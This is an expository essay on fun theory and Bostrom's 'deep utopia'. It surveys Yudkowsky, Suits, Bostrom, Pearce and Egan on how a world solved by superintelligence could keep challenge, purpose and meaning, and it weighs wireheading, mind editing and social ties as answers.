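# Fun Theory and the Design of Utopias That Preserve Challenge

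## What fun theory is and the problem it tries to solve

Fun theory is the study of what would make life worth living in a world without forced hardship. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, was using the name by 2002 and developed the subject in a series of essays between December 2008 and January 2009. He uses "fun" broadly to include amusement, absorbing work, learning, love and the sense that one's own choices matter. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts the essays, describes the subject as how to design for fun in a future society. The subject's standard questions include how much fun the universe contains and whether people will ever run out of it.

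Almost everyone wants less hunger, illness and drudgery, yet when a writer describes a world without them, readers tend to find it dull, and sometimes repellent. George Orwell complained about this in *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*, and *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of his series, repeats Orwell's remark that the inhabitants of perfect universes have "no spontaneous gaiety".

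People may need hardship, in which case getting rid of it would be a mistake, or authors may just have been bad at imagining life without it. Yudkowsky favored the second explanation. He conceded to the defenders of hardship that a good life needs difficulty, but denied that it needs the difficulties people happen to have now. He called the goal eutopia, a future that is actually good to live in rather than one that only sounds good.

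### The friendly superintelligence

The puzzle matters only if the hardship really could be eliminated. Fun theory therefore starts from the very large assumption that somebody builds a superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly every task) whose goal is to do what is good for people. Yudkowsky calls such a machine Friendly AI.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and then use its powers well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and human nature becomes fully malleable, so technology can easily change a person's moods and desires. Bostrom calls the result a solved world, where mature technology and good government have dealt with all practical problems. Its inhabitants live in a post-instrumental condition, meaning that no practical result depends on human effort.

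These assumptions rule out the usual plots. A benevolent machine cannot be a hidden tyrant, and good government prevents a small group from hoarding the benefits. The assumption that minds are malleable is more awkward, because it gives the superintelligence an easy way to deal with bored citizens, which is to switch their boredom off. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate and hard question. Fun theory assumes that someone can and asks what comes next.

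Even on these terms, logic limits what the machine can do. If a superintelligence carries a climber to the summit, it cannot also make it true that she climbed there. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman finds the same limit in mathematics and exploration, since nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone has already seen. If machines discover everything there is to discover, humans can no longer live lives of discovery, however kind the machines are. Lederman adds that his dread does not depend on whether this takes two years or two hundred, which is a good reason to think the puzzle concerns values more than forecasts.

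Fun theory doesn't require the superintelligence to be a companion or a ruler. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that powerful AIs could probably be "neither sentient nor meddlesome". If so, a designer can decide how far the machine intrudes on daily life, however powerful it is.

### From Suits to Bostrom

The philosopher Bernard Suits reached much the same question through games in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*. Its hero is the insect from Aesop's fable who would rather play all summer than store food, and in Suits's version he defends that choice until he dies. Suits imagined people whose machines supply any material good as soon as they think of it. He argued that they would have nothing left to do but play games, which he understood as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

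Yudkowsky came to the problem through science fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character edits his own mind so that carving table legs stays absorbing for a very long time. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether everyone with an endless life would have to do the same. He wanted an answer that required neither such self-editing nor wireheading, which means acting directly on the brain to produce pleasure without the activities that usually cause it. He suggested a growing supply of complex new problems that break down into smaller ones, with emotional rewards for the steps as well as the final solution.

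One inexhaustible and acceptable kind of fun is enough to refute the view that endless life must become tedious, and he did not claim that his was the best kind. He called the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumes that people keep part of the human mind indefinitely.

Yudkowsky's later essays discuss other books. *31 Laws of Fun* objects to the machine minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels, which vastly outclass the humans they live alongside, and to the gods in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, because beings that powerful take the leading role away from the human characters. John C. Wright's Golden Oecumene surrounds its citizens with temptations so dangerous that they must never once lapse in willpower. These worlds have different faults, which may be why Yudkowsky ended up with a long list of requirements rather than a single principle.

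LessWrong's archive dates the opening essay to 17 December 2008 and four more to the days through 22 December, and *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists over two dozen in all. Two of Yudkowsky's positions had shifted since 2002. He had argued then that because human emotions suit a hostile universe, no one could write a story about life after superintelligence that present-day readers would experience as fun. In 2009 he was advising authors who wanted to try. His 2002 page also left open that an objective morality might make the whole topic of fun irrelevant. The later essays judge whether an answer is correct by a test anyone can apply, which LessWrong's guide to the series describes as asking whether, on reflection, you would actually want this for yourself and others.

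Academics took up the subject slowly. Yudkowsky uses the term "fun space" for the set of problems hard enough to interest a given mind and easy enough for it to learn from. In *Artificial Fun* (2016), Ziesche and Yampolskiy widened the term to cover all the non-boring activities that minds could perform, and asked which of those activities are open to different kinds of mind. *Automation and Utopia* (2019), by John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues that people could welcome the end of work, and draws on Suits for what they might do afterwards. Bostrom's 2024 book goes beyond employment to consider a point where machines threaten to make effort unnecessary in leisure as well.

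### Good news and ordinary days

*Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that imagined utopias disappoint largely because people tend to picture the moment they hear about a wonderful future instead of daily life in it. "You don't have to work anymore!" is splendid news, but a typical moment ten years later would tell them far more about what living in that future is like.

*31 Laws of Fun* gives the example of a tired, poor peasant who hears that Heaven has no work and streets of gold. The news thrills him only because it promises an end to his present hardship. After two months there, the contrast with his old life has faded, and free time and gold streets no longer excite him. His mistake was to treat his excitement about the change as evidence of how good life would be after it.

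The argument is easy to take too far. It shows that delight at the news is a poor guide to the life that follows, but it doesn't make relief any less valuable. If the peasant's back has stopped aching, he is better off on the sixtieth day even if he no longer notices. So a list of abolished evils can be accurate, and abolishing them can be worth every effort, but the list still includes almost nothing about how people spend an ordinary day.

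Another mistake Yudkowsky names is filling utopia with things that people think they ought to enjoy. His example is again Heaven. Believers suppose that they should like praying, so no one points out that singing hymns forever sounds tedious. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* who had spent two years at Bible college replied that this is a caricature. The hymns come from an earlier passage of Revelation, in the middle of the apocalypse, while the closing chapters promise an end to death and pain and don't mention endless singing. That is a fair criticism of the example, but the mistake is real, and a secular author can make it just as easily by filling utopia with lectures meant to improve people.

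Theologians have faced the boredom problem for much longer than futurists have. Some hold what the philosopher Jonathan Hill calls a dynamic view of heaven, in which the blessed advance forever in their relationship to God. This is very close to Yudkowsky's answer. Hill defends the opposite view. He argues that the boredom problem rests on a false assumption, that people become bored by default once activity stops holding their interest. In his view, a serene person, who desires only to continue as they are, cannot become bored.

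If Hill is right, a good world without challenge is at least possible, and boredom alone cannot justify difficulty. The defender of challenge must then use the reflective test and ask how many people would want to become serene in that sense. Some would, but many would probably feel that they had lost something. A designer cannot assume this, because it is a claim about what people value.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, observes that authors with a cause to promote describe their perfect society as comforting and safe. He thinks a future that really was better would disturb a visitor from the present because it was better. *31 Laws of Fun* gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who would find some of the present delightful and some of it horrifying, and Yudkowsky attributes the horror to progress. One commenter asked how anyone knows that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified.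 Discomfort is weak evidence that a world is better, since worse worlds disturb visitors too, but this idea does explain why utopias that comfort their authors so often bore other people.

### What the theory is for

*The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives three reasons for studying fun theory. The most practical is hope. Opponents of life extension often treat eternal boredom as a decisive objection, and the novelist Susan Ertz joked that millions long for immortality but cannot fill a rainy Sunday afternoon. Describing a very long life that the listener would want is more persuasive than pointing out flaws in the objection, which can leave the listener unmoved. Yudkowsky also thought that people will not work towards a future they cannot imagine enjoying. This is plausible, but he offered it as common sense and did not measure whether better utopias recruit anyone.

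His next reason concerns theodicy, the attempt to justify why God permits evil. A believer may say that suffering teaches responsibility and self-reliance, and that a painless world would be a padded nursery. A critic who can offer only such a world as an alternative will struggle to answer this. Fun theory lets the critic agree that self-reliance matters and then ask whether the present world is well designed to produce it. Losing both legs in a crash caused by another driver, for example, is a poor way to learn self-reliance. The critic does not need to describe the best possible world, only one that is clearly better than this one and keeps what the believer values. The argument is strongest against defences that appeal to character and responsibility. A believer can avoid it by appealing to purposes beyond human understanding.

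The remaining reason concerns how to build AI. Working through the details shows how many separate things a worthwhile life involves, including novelty, challenge, individuality, other people and felt happiness. A future missing just one of them can be dreadful. LessWrong's page gives the example of a future optimised only for pleasure, which ends in wireheading, an eternity of bliss with no other experience. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly make a universe containing nothing of value, because so few possible goals would produce all of these things. He thought people tend to overlook this because, when they imagine an inhuman future, they remove a few obviously human pleasures, such as the taste of peanut butter, but assume without noticing that minds will still get bored and enjoy finishing a task.

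The theory gives good reasons not to use it as a specification, a set of goals for someone to program into a machine. The more complicated human values turn out to be, the less anyone should trust a short list of them, including the one in *31 Laws of Fun*. *31 Laws of Fun* addresses authors and futurists, leaves satisfying every requirement at once as an exercise for the reader, and warns that its list is incomplete. Yudkowsky remarks that he happened not to write about humour, so a machine that pursued only those 31 items could build a world without laughter.

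### The designer's choices

A solved world still needs decisions, and the early ones narrow the later ones.

1. **Which purposes survive.** When machines do everything better, some reasons for making an effort disappear and others do not. The designer has to know which are left before arranging anything around them.
2. **Whether to change people or their surroundings.** The cure for boredom could be a more interesting life or a brain that no longer gets bored.
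3. **Where difficulty comes from.** Nature has stopped supplying it, so people may have to choose their own obstacles, as the players of a game do.
4. **How to keep up novelty.** Long lives use up new experiences, and quick minds use them up faster.
5. **How much the superintelligence helps.** Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, sees two dangers here. Very strong help can cut the link between people's choices and what happens to them, and help that people believe to be fully reliable can remove the pressure to use their own strength.
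6. **How bad failure may be.** The designer has to say what shortcuts stay within reach, whether anyone can still get badly hurt, and whether the same rules hold everywhere.

A utopia whose design answers all six can still be a bad place to live. One way to check is to describe an ordinary life there years after the utopia begins. Another is to look at people today who are already free of some of the old necessities. Even if a design passed both checks, one could still object in principle that a challenge may not be much of a challenge if somebody arranged it for your benefit and could call it off at any moment.

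## Which purposes would survive if machines did everything better

Bostrom sorts utopias by how much of the effort of living they remove. The oldest kind improves government and culture. People still fall ill and have to share out scarce goods, but the laws are fair and everyone gets decent care. A post-scarcity utopia adds abundance, as in the medieval Land of Cockayne, where a peasant could feast and rest as long as he liked. In a post-work utopia, machines produce that abundance, so nobody needs a job. In a post-instrumental utopia, even people's efforts at home and in their spare time are unnecessary.

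Daniel S. Smith illustrates this step with Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be clean before he noticed, and a pill or a swarm of tiny robots would keep him fitter than the gym does. Bostrom's scale has one more level beyond this, according to The Independent. He calls it plastic utopia because human nature is malleable there.

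In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom compares chores to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts of its body together. Having to earn the rent and look after your teeth similarly holds a human life together and gives it shape. Everyone so far, even the very rich, has lived with some of these necessities, so there is no direct evidence of what people would be like without them.

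### Shallow and deep redundancy

People are shallowly redundant when machines do every paid job better and more cheaply, and deeply redundant when human effort is also no longer useful outside paid work, such as for keeping fit or raising children.

Wealth alone has not stopped people from working. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need jobs. Bostrom guesses in the Clearer Thinking interview that people now work perhaps only a quarter less, because they used most of the gain to consume more. Under full automation, people might still want more, but they couldn't get it by working if machines did the same work better for less money.

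Bostrom regards this as the easier problem. According to Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review, Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation, and to develop their abilities without an employer. A *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor highlights two of his more reassuring comparisons, to retired people and to children, who already live without jobs and whom hardly anyone thinks of as failures.

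Some paid work might last anyway. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom gives priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples, since customers might want a human even if a machine could do the same work. Chace, another reviewer of the book, notes that some customers might insist on a conscious practitioner, but that conscious machines could then take those jobs too. A preference for humans as such would survive the arrival of conscious machines, but it could hardly provide jobs for everyone.

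### What is left of shopping, exercise, learning and parenting

Bostrom tests for deep redundancy one activity at a time. He takes something people do outside work and seem to value for itself, supposes a machine supplies the practical result for free, and asks what reason anyone would still have to do it. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports that many of these activities have a large practical component and lose much of their appeal once a person's involvement no longer helps.

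People shop to get things that suit them, but an AI that knew your taste better than you do could choose them all, and anything you picked yourself would probably be slightly worse. You could still enjoy browsing with a friend, but you would no longer need to find anything. Chace adds that gardening and antique collecting would suffer in the same way. A collector who could have any antique on request would have less reason to hunt for one.

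Losing the health reason for exercise would affect some people more than others. If tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, people who run only to stay healthy would gladly stop. Someone who loves running would lose little she cares about except the belief that it is good for her. That belief may matter more than she thinks, because it is often her reason for getting out of bed to run.

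Learning would probably survive longer. Bostrom told Bi that to put a new skill directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the current state of the synapses, the connections between brain cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the skill without damaging existing knowledge or altering the personality too much, and make those changes, of which there might be billions or trillions. Bostrom thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, reading, talking and thinking remain the best ways to alter your own mind.

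Once such editing works, a person could know ancient Greek by morning, so wanting to know it would no longer be a reason to spend ten years studying it. She might still choose the ten years because she enjoys working out difficult sentences.

Parenting is the hardest of the four because a parent's mistakes affect the child, whereas someone who chooses an ugly lamp lives with it themselves. Suppose an AI nanny were better than any human at every part of raising a child, and even its flaws were chosen to be good for the child. The worry, as Arena Magazine puts it, is that what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do some harm.

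In the interview with Bi, Bostrom replies that continuing a relationship between the same two people has value. If a robot that looked and behaved just like a father, but was a better parent, took his place one night and nobody ever noticed, many people would still think something had gone wrong, since the child would now love someone who was no longer there.

This is convincing for a child who already knows her father, but it doesn't explain why a newborn, who has no such history with anyone, should get a human parent. A parent could reduce the harm by leaving the teaching and the night feeds to machines, as rich families have long done with nannies, and some people would find that perfectly good parenthood. Chace also reports that raising children would fill only a small part of a very long life.

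So even under this test, these activities keep whatever value came from enjoying them and, most clearly with parenting, whatever value depends on a particular person doing them.

### Five lines of defence

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he starts with nothing and adds one kind of value at a time. He says that ending human and animal suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world, then sets that aside to ask what positive goods such a world could contain.

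1. **Pleasure.** Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He suggests that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing".
2. **Texture of experience.** Here the pleasure comes with rich mental content, such as the appreciation of beauty, the understanding of a truth or the admiration of goodness. Scott Alexander, whose *Book Review* covers Bostrom's solutions in detail, imagines a reader whom technology has given the judgement of a great critic, and who spends eternity with great books.
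3. **Activity done for its own sake.** Philosophers call such activity autotelic, and *New Book Summary*, a digest from the website ToSummarise, gives games, art and relationships as examples. Alexander's picture is a comfortable British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and ends the day with Jane Austen by the fire.
4. **Artificial purpose.** People adopt a goal so as to have something to pursue, and build into it a ban on the easy methods. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into eighteen holes with a golf club, so asking a machine to put it there would not achieve the goal.
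5. **Sociocultural entanglement.** Ties to other people and to traditions can call for something that only you can do. One example is a gift that you make by hand to express what you feel for someone.

These defences answer different complaints. Someone could have the pleasure and the texture while lying still, so they won't satisfy a person who wants to be active. Walks and golf will, but nobody depends on the golf ball reaching the hole, so they don't help a person who wants to be needed. Bostrom grants that some people will call such a purpose fake. Only the social ties offer anything to someone who feels this way.

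The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom passes too quickly over a better answer, which is that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. A person who had learned to live well without being needed would be much like Hill's serene soul in heaven and would not need the fifth defence. This is a good answer for anyone who can accept it, but it does little for someone who wants to be useful and wants to keep that desire.

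### The Everest pledge

Bostrom's simplest case of a social purpose needs only two people. In Alexander's retelling, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, and technology can make A sad if A can't keep the pledge unaided. B cares about A and so has a reason to climb, and a machine can't climb in B's place. A also benefits from knowing that they helped someone who was short of purposes.

In Bostrom's own version, B wants A's preferences to be satisfied, and A prefers that B do something by herself, such as climb a mountain. This gives B a stronger reason to climb than A's pledge to be sad if she doesn't. A machine could cure A's sadness directly, and then B could stay at home. But cheering A up wouldn't satisfy A's preference that B climb the mountain. The machine could only delete that preference, and B might reasonably feel that this wouldn't give A what A wanted.

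The pledge can also do harm, because A will be sad if B fails. Suppose the purpose is worth *v* to B whether or not the climb succeeds, B succeeds with probability *p*, and A's sadness would be a loss of *s*. Ignoring A's satisfaction at helping, their expected combined gain from the pledge is *v* − (1 − *p*)*s*. If *v* is 10, *s* is 40 and B succeeds nine times in ten, they gain 6. If B succeeds only half the time, they lose 10. A harder climb gives B more of a challenge, but it also raises the chance that A ends up miserable for the sake of giving B something to do.

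Bostrom admits that the two-person case is "a bit hokey", and Alexander finds it a little gimmicky. They are right, although B's purpose is real in the sense that the climb makes a difference to A. The case is contrived because of the origin of A's wish. A has no other reason to care whether B climbs Everest, and could drop the wish tomorrow without losing anything else of value.

One test is whether the wish would exist if nobody lacked purposes. A's wish fails this test. Alexander's more natural example is a sporting competition that the player's community cares about, such as the World Cup. The supporters' wish to win passes easily, because they already have it and didn't adopt it as a favour to the players.

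### Promises, rituals and the dead

Many ordinary obligations pass the same test. You can hand a machine a promise to deliver a result, but not a promise to do something yourself. If you promised your neighbour a mended fence, she will probably be happy with one that a robot mended. Greenberg's example of the second kind, in the Clearer Thinking interview, is a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one in a second, but the couple asked you because they wanted your thoughts, not to keep you busy, and they may be disappointed if you put none into it.

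Bostrom says some traditions also require people to take part, so they wouldn't count as continuing if robots performed every step of the ceremony. Alexander points out that nobody can send a robot to fast on their behalf on Yom Kippur or go to church for them at Easter.

Alexander is not sure that religion would survive much greater intelligence. People might work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, many rituals would lose their point. If one proves correct in every detail, going to church could come to feel like doing your taxes. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they had edited out their tendency to sin.

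These are serious problems for petition and confession. They matter less for thanksgiving and mourning, and hardly at all for secular customs that never depended on a disputed fact. Also, many believers already think God could do everything they do better than they can, yet they don't conclude that their own efforts are pointless.

Obligations to the dead are firmer. Alexander imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Only they can do this, and she can't change her mind or release them, as A can with B. A machine could preserve her photographs forever, but that isn't the same as a grandchild thinking about her. However, remembering her might take only a few evenings a year, which leaves most of a ten-thousand-year life to fill.

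Bostrom expects that there are many more reasons of this sort than people can now see. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which are present but invisible in daylight. Once people had dealt with hunger, war and rent, they could attend to fainter values, such as the shape of a life or a friendship. The significance of an artwork often depends on who made it and why, so someone who treated her life as a work of art would have to do much of it herself.

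This idea is attractive but hard to check. The ancestors, traditions and works of art that Bostrom mentions already matter to people, which is some evidence for it. But these may be most of what there is, and we may find nothing much larger once our more urgent concerns are gone.

### Status and politics

Status stays scarce however rich everyone gets. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to build a bigger one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Smith makes the same point using places at Oxford and Harvard.

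Scarcity doesn't guarantee that people will have something to do, though. If machines design and build the yachts, the owners only have to ask, and the contest depends on who controls more resources. Competition for status gives people a use for their effort only where rank depends on their own performance, as it does in most sports. Even then, one person rises only if another falls. A designer could keep a whole population busy this way and leave half of it feeling like losers.

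Politics looks more promising, and Alexander complains that Bostrom barely touches on it, although many philosophers have considered it the most human of activities. Good government would settle who gets fed, but not disagreements about values, such as how much danger adults should be free to choose for themselves. A superintelligence might predict how everyone would vote and give them excellent advice, but people often want a say as well as a good result. In a utopia with a single worldwide government, though, one vote among billions would still have almost no effect on the outcome.

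### Groups in which one person matters

Yudkowsky discussed the problem of numbers in *Dunbar's Function* (2008), named after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who calculated a maximum human group size of 148, usually rounded to 150. The confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true figure, ran from 100 to 230, and Yudkowsky thinks the number is more or less bogus if taken literally. Hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members. Close-knit online groups are most common at 50 to 60, and small task forces may hold together best at around seven.

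His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. People who live among billions are unlikely to know their president or influence their country's politics, yet they often behave as if they could. They constantly hear about improbably rich and good-looking strangers, and they are unlikely to find an important profession in which they can be the best. In a band of forty people, it would be much easier to be the best at something everyone cares about, or to change the outcome of an argument.

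A designer could therefore let people live much of their lives in small communities. But a community small enough for one member to matter is also small enough for the others to keep her in line, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. Hutterite farming communities, which belong to a Protestant sect that holds property in common, had a rule that they must split on reaching 150 members. They explained that peer pressure could not control behaviour beyond that size. Large societies offer an escape from this pressure and a far wider choice of things to be good at.

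Small communities also protect people less from competition with machines than from competition with other people. The best storyteller in a band of forty no longer competes with eight billion humans, but if a superintelligence can tell a better story to anyone who asks, her skill still isn't needed. Her storytelling matters only if her friends want to hear the story from her.

### Other people as a source of difficulty

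*Interpersonal Entanglement*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, addresses a closely related question. It begins with a joke from an online chat that life in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky treats the lair as a minimum standard. He argues that anyone whose vision of the future would be less fun should settle for the lair, and he thinks this rules out a surprising number of utopias, including the Christian heaven.

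Yudkowsky wants to keep human partners partly because they are difficult, and he objects to replacing them with catgirls, whom he takes to be made-to-order partners with no inner life. Human brains are still the most complicated things people have to deal with. Love can be more complex than being kind to friends, negotiating with allies or outwitting enemies, because it involves some of all three. Sympathy also links the two minds, so each winces when the other does. If undemanding substitutes replaced human lovers, most people would lose the most complex thing they ever do.

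Bostrom is less certain. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he wonders whether the dislike of AI companions is just a generational habit, and says that some of them may be conscious and better friends than most humans are. Greenberg answers that talking to something without feelings would lose much of its meaning for him.

A conscious companion would deal with Greenberg's worry, but it would deal with Yudkowsky's only if it also had wishes of its own that could clash with yours. Anyone designing a companion to please you has a reason to leave such wishes out.

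The defence from social ties has a weak point. Nothing in the design of a solved world forces people to go on needing each other, so the ties will last only if people still want them, and they may not. A friend told Greenberg that she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that she couldn't say the same of all her friends.

### Whether a life needs to be useful to have meaning

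Someone with friends, rituals and skill at golf could still ask whether her life had meaning. Bostrom examines this question mainly through the work of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that meaning is objective, so you can't give your life meaning just by deciding it has some or by adjusting your brain until it feels that way. As Chace summarises the theory, a meaningful life should improve over its course and include some originality and some help to others.

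Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, requires a meaningful life to be orientated towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. This is a problem for utopia because human effort adds nothing if machines would have produced at least as much value anyway. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would not meet this requirement. But he asks why it isn't enough that a person could still be virtuous and could love and appreciate the good around her, of which a solved world would have far more than ours.

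Most people would say that a nurse's life has more meaning than the life of someone who only admires nurses, however sincerely. But the comparison is persuasive because patients would suffer if nobody helped them. In a solved world, no patients need human help, so the admirer isn't neglecting anyone. Her life may still have less meaning than the nurse's, but she can't be blamed for it in the way that an idle bystander could be today.

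Bostrom then proposes his own theory, on which meaning is an "encompassing transcendental purpose". According to Chace, an encompassing purpose absorbs much of a person's time and energy, and a transcendental one serves something beyond their everyday life. Chace attributes these conditions to Metz, but Hammerton describes the theory as Bostrom's, assembled from parts of earlier theories. The crucial difference from Metz's theory is that Bostrom's doesn't require anyone to produce good, because loving and appreciating the good can be enough.

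The smaller social purposes do badly on this theory. Remembering a grandmother reaches beyond everyday life but takes up too little of it. The centuries that Egan's character spends carving table legs take up enough time, but the work serves nothing beyond the carver. A lifelong religious vocation could meet both conditions, and perhaps devotion to an art or a tradition could too. Bostrom has shown that a theory of meaning can make room for utopia. Hammerton objects that he doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals, so a reader who already agreed with Metz has little reason to change their mind.

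How much meaning a solved world can contain depends largely on how widely a person's contribution has to matter. It can contain a great deal if it's enough for her to make a difference to a family or a small community, whose members want her in particular, but almost none if she has to make a difference to how well the world goes overall. Alexander observes that most people today don't make that kind of difference either, and are just getting by. Compared with an average life now, the loss might be fairly small, though it would be much greater for people whose work prevents disasters or cures diseases.

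More recent philosophical work has mostly focused on what would be lost. In a 2025 reply to Bostrom, Miloš Agatonović argued that the idea of a solved world leaves out how closely meaning and values are tied to work. Lederman's fear about discovery is narrower, which makes it harder to answer by pointing to social ties, since a friend's affection can't make anyone the first to prove a theorem. In remarks to Bi, also in 2025, Bostrom called relationships one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive.

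Bostrom argues that even if lives in utopia were short of meaning, pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Hammerton's most important complaint is that, while this may be true, it needs an account of how to weigh different goods against one another, and Bostrom doesn't give one. If enough pleasure can compensate for any loss of meaning, a designer who can supply unlimited pleasure needs to preserve challenge only for people who enjoy it. If a good life instead needs some minimum of meaning, no amount of pleasure can make up for falling below it, and the designer has to find people something worthwhile to do even if they are already blissfully happy and have not asked.

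## Changing people or changing their surroundings

A designer who runs short of worthwhile things for people to do could instead change the people, making them as serene as Hill's souls in heaven so that they no longer missed a challenge. The case for altering minds is better than its reputation, though a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected to "solving" purposelessness by engineering it out of ourselves, and many people would agree with that objection.

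### Bliss as a floor

Alexander's *Book Review* describes a form of wireheading far more refined than Bostrom's drug addict on a mattress. You walk through the woods at sunrise and feel, all at once, your joy at the birth of your first child, Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity and St Teresa's ecstasy before God. In the afternoon you walk somewhere else and feel a different mixture. If this seems meaningless, technicians can add the feeling of meaning, which some people already get from MDMA.

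Following Bostrom, Alexander argues that this possibility limits how bad utopia can be. Anyone can choose safe bliss over the life a designer offers, so she never has to settle for a life worth less to her than safe bliss, even if the designer fails at everything else.

This floor is high only for someone who thinks that enough pleasure can make up for anything else a life lacks. Someone in perfect bliss also has no wish to leave it, so a person who retreats there after one bad decade may never try anything else that utopia offers.

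Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview that people who look down on this sort of pleasure might easily change their minds if they sampled it. But pleasure that strong would probably change their minds whether or not they had been right to resist. In a fairer test, the sceptic would return to her ordinary mood and give her verdict a few months later. If she still thought she had been missing something important, that would be evidence for Bostrom's view.

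As Alexander puts it, though, she worried that she might feel happy and full of meaning when her feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible", not that she would feel bored or empty.

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, wants to raise everyone's happiness while keeping it responsive to what happens to them. *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his 1995 manifesto, proposes to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals, through gene editing, new drugs and brain technology. Pearce calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

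Pearce argues that pain and low mood evolved only because they helped genes to spread, so nobody should assume that they are good for the creatures that feel them. But they also carry information, and someone who felt no pain might leave her hand on a hot stove. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce said that a "more civilized signalling system" could replace the biology of suffering. The Effective Altruism Forum's profile, *David Pearce*, contrasts his "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" with bliss that stays at its maximum whatever happens.

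Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −10 (agony) to +10 (joy), and engineers move the range to between +20 and +40. Touching a hot stove might lower her mood from 35 to 22. She would still snatch her hand away, although 22 is better than anything she can feel today. She could also still prefer one book, friend or career to another, because some things would still feel better than others. This helps explain why Pearce thinks his project is compatible with many different sets of values.

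So Pearce's proposal alters minds but doesn't make challenge pointless. A climber with the new range could still want to reach the summit and be less happy if she failed. She would lose only the ability to feel bad, which hardly anyone would regret in the case of toothache or depression, but grief is a harder case. A widow whose mood fell from 38 to 21 would know what she had lost and might miss her husband for years, yet she would feel better than any bride now feels on her wedding day. People would disagree about whether this was a merciful form of grief or not grief at all.

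*31 Laws of Fun* describes a more modest reform that keeps pain but makes it proportionate. You might still get a painful blister from a stove, but a two-second lapse of attention wouldn't put you in a wheelchair for life. Yudkowsky rules out eliminating all pain in fiction, but leaves open whether it would be right in reality.

Pearce suggests that the belief that people need emotional pain may one day sound quaint. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* supports him with examples from the nineteenth century, when some doctors opposed pain relief. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics, called labour pains "a most desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". In 1847, a medical journal published the view that pain was vital to surgery. These doctors had mistaken a pain they were used to for one that patients needed, and people today could be making the same mistake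 about emotional pain. But surgery still achieves its purpose under anaesthetic, while love might not give people everything they want from it if losing someone could never make them unhappy.

Pearce also has an argument from safety, which appears in Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019). He claims that people who were happy by constitution could not even conceive of making a germ to kill everyone. This is much too confident, since idealists can be happy and Pearce himself thinks an idealist might use such a weapon.

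### Peer and the table legs

Peer, in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), shows what can happen when happiness no longer depends on what a person is doing. He is a software copy of a man named David Hawthorne and expects to live forever. A program called his exoself rewrites his mind at random intervals, usually decades apart, to give him a new passion. He chose this and programmed the exoself himself. He has spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he makes table legs on a lathe. He has 162,329 of them in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. This passion lasts seventy-six years in all.

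In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls the passage "utterly horrifying" and says his whole series on fun theory could be seen as a reply to Egan. Yudkowsky might carve one table leg himself if he learned something from it. But Peer can't learn anything from carving his 162,329th that he didn't learn from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

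His better argument is that the table legs don't explain Peer's happiness, because an edit to his brain could attach the same delight to anything. Peer could just as well have modified himself to enjoy noughts and crosses, or to lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms.

Kate, whom Peer loves, asks him why he can't let himself get bored with things and move on. He replies that she is dissatisfied most of the time, and that she has chosen this as deliberately and arbitrarily as he has chosen his passions. He is right that it is a choice, since anyone who can delete boredom must decide whether to keep it. Another character, Maria, misses the Sydney she has lost but knows she could rebuild it in every detail. Because she chooses not to, she begins to feel that she has no right to be homesick.

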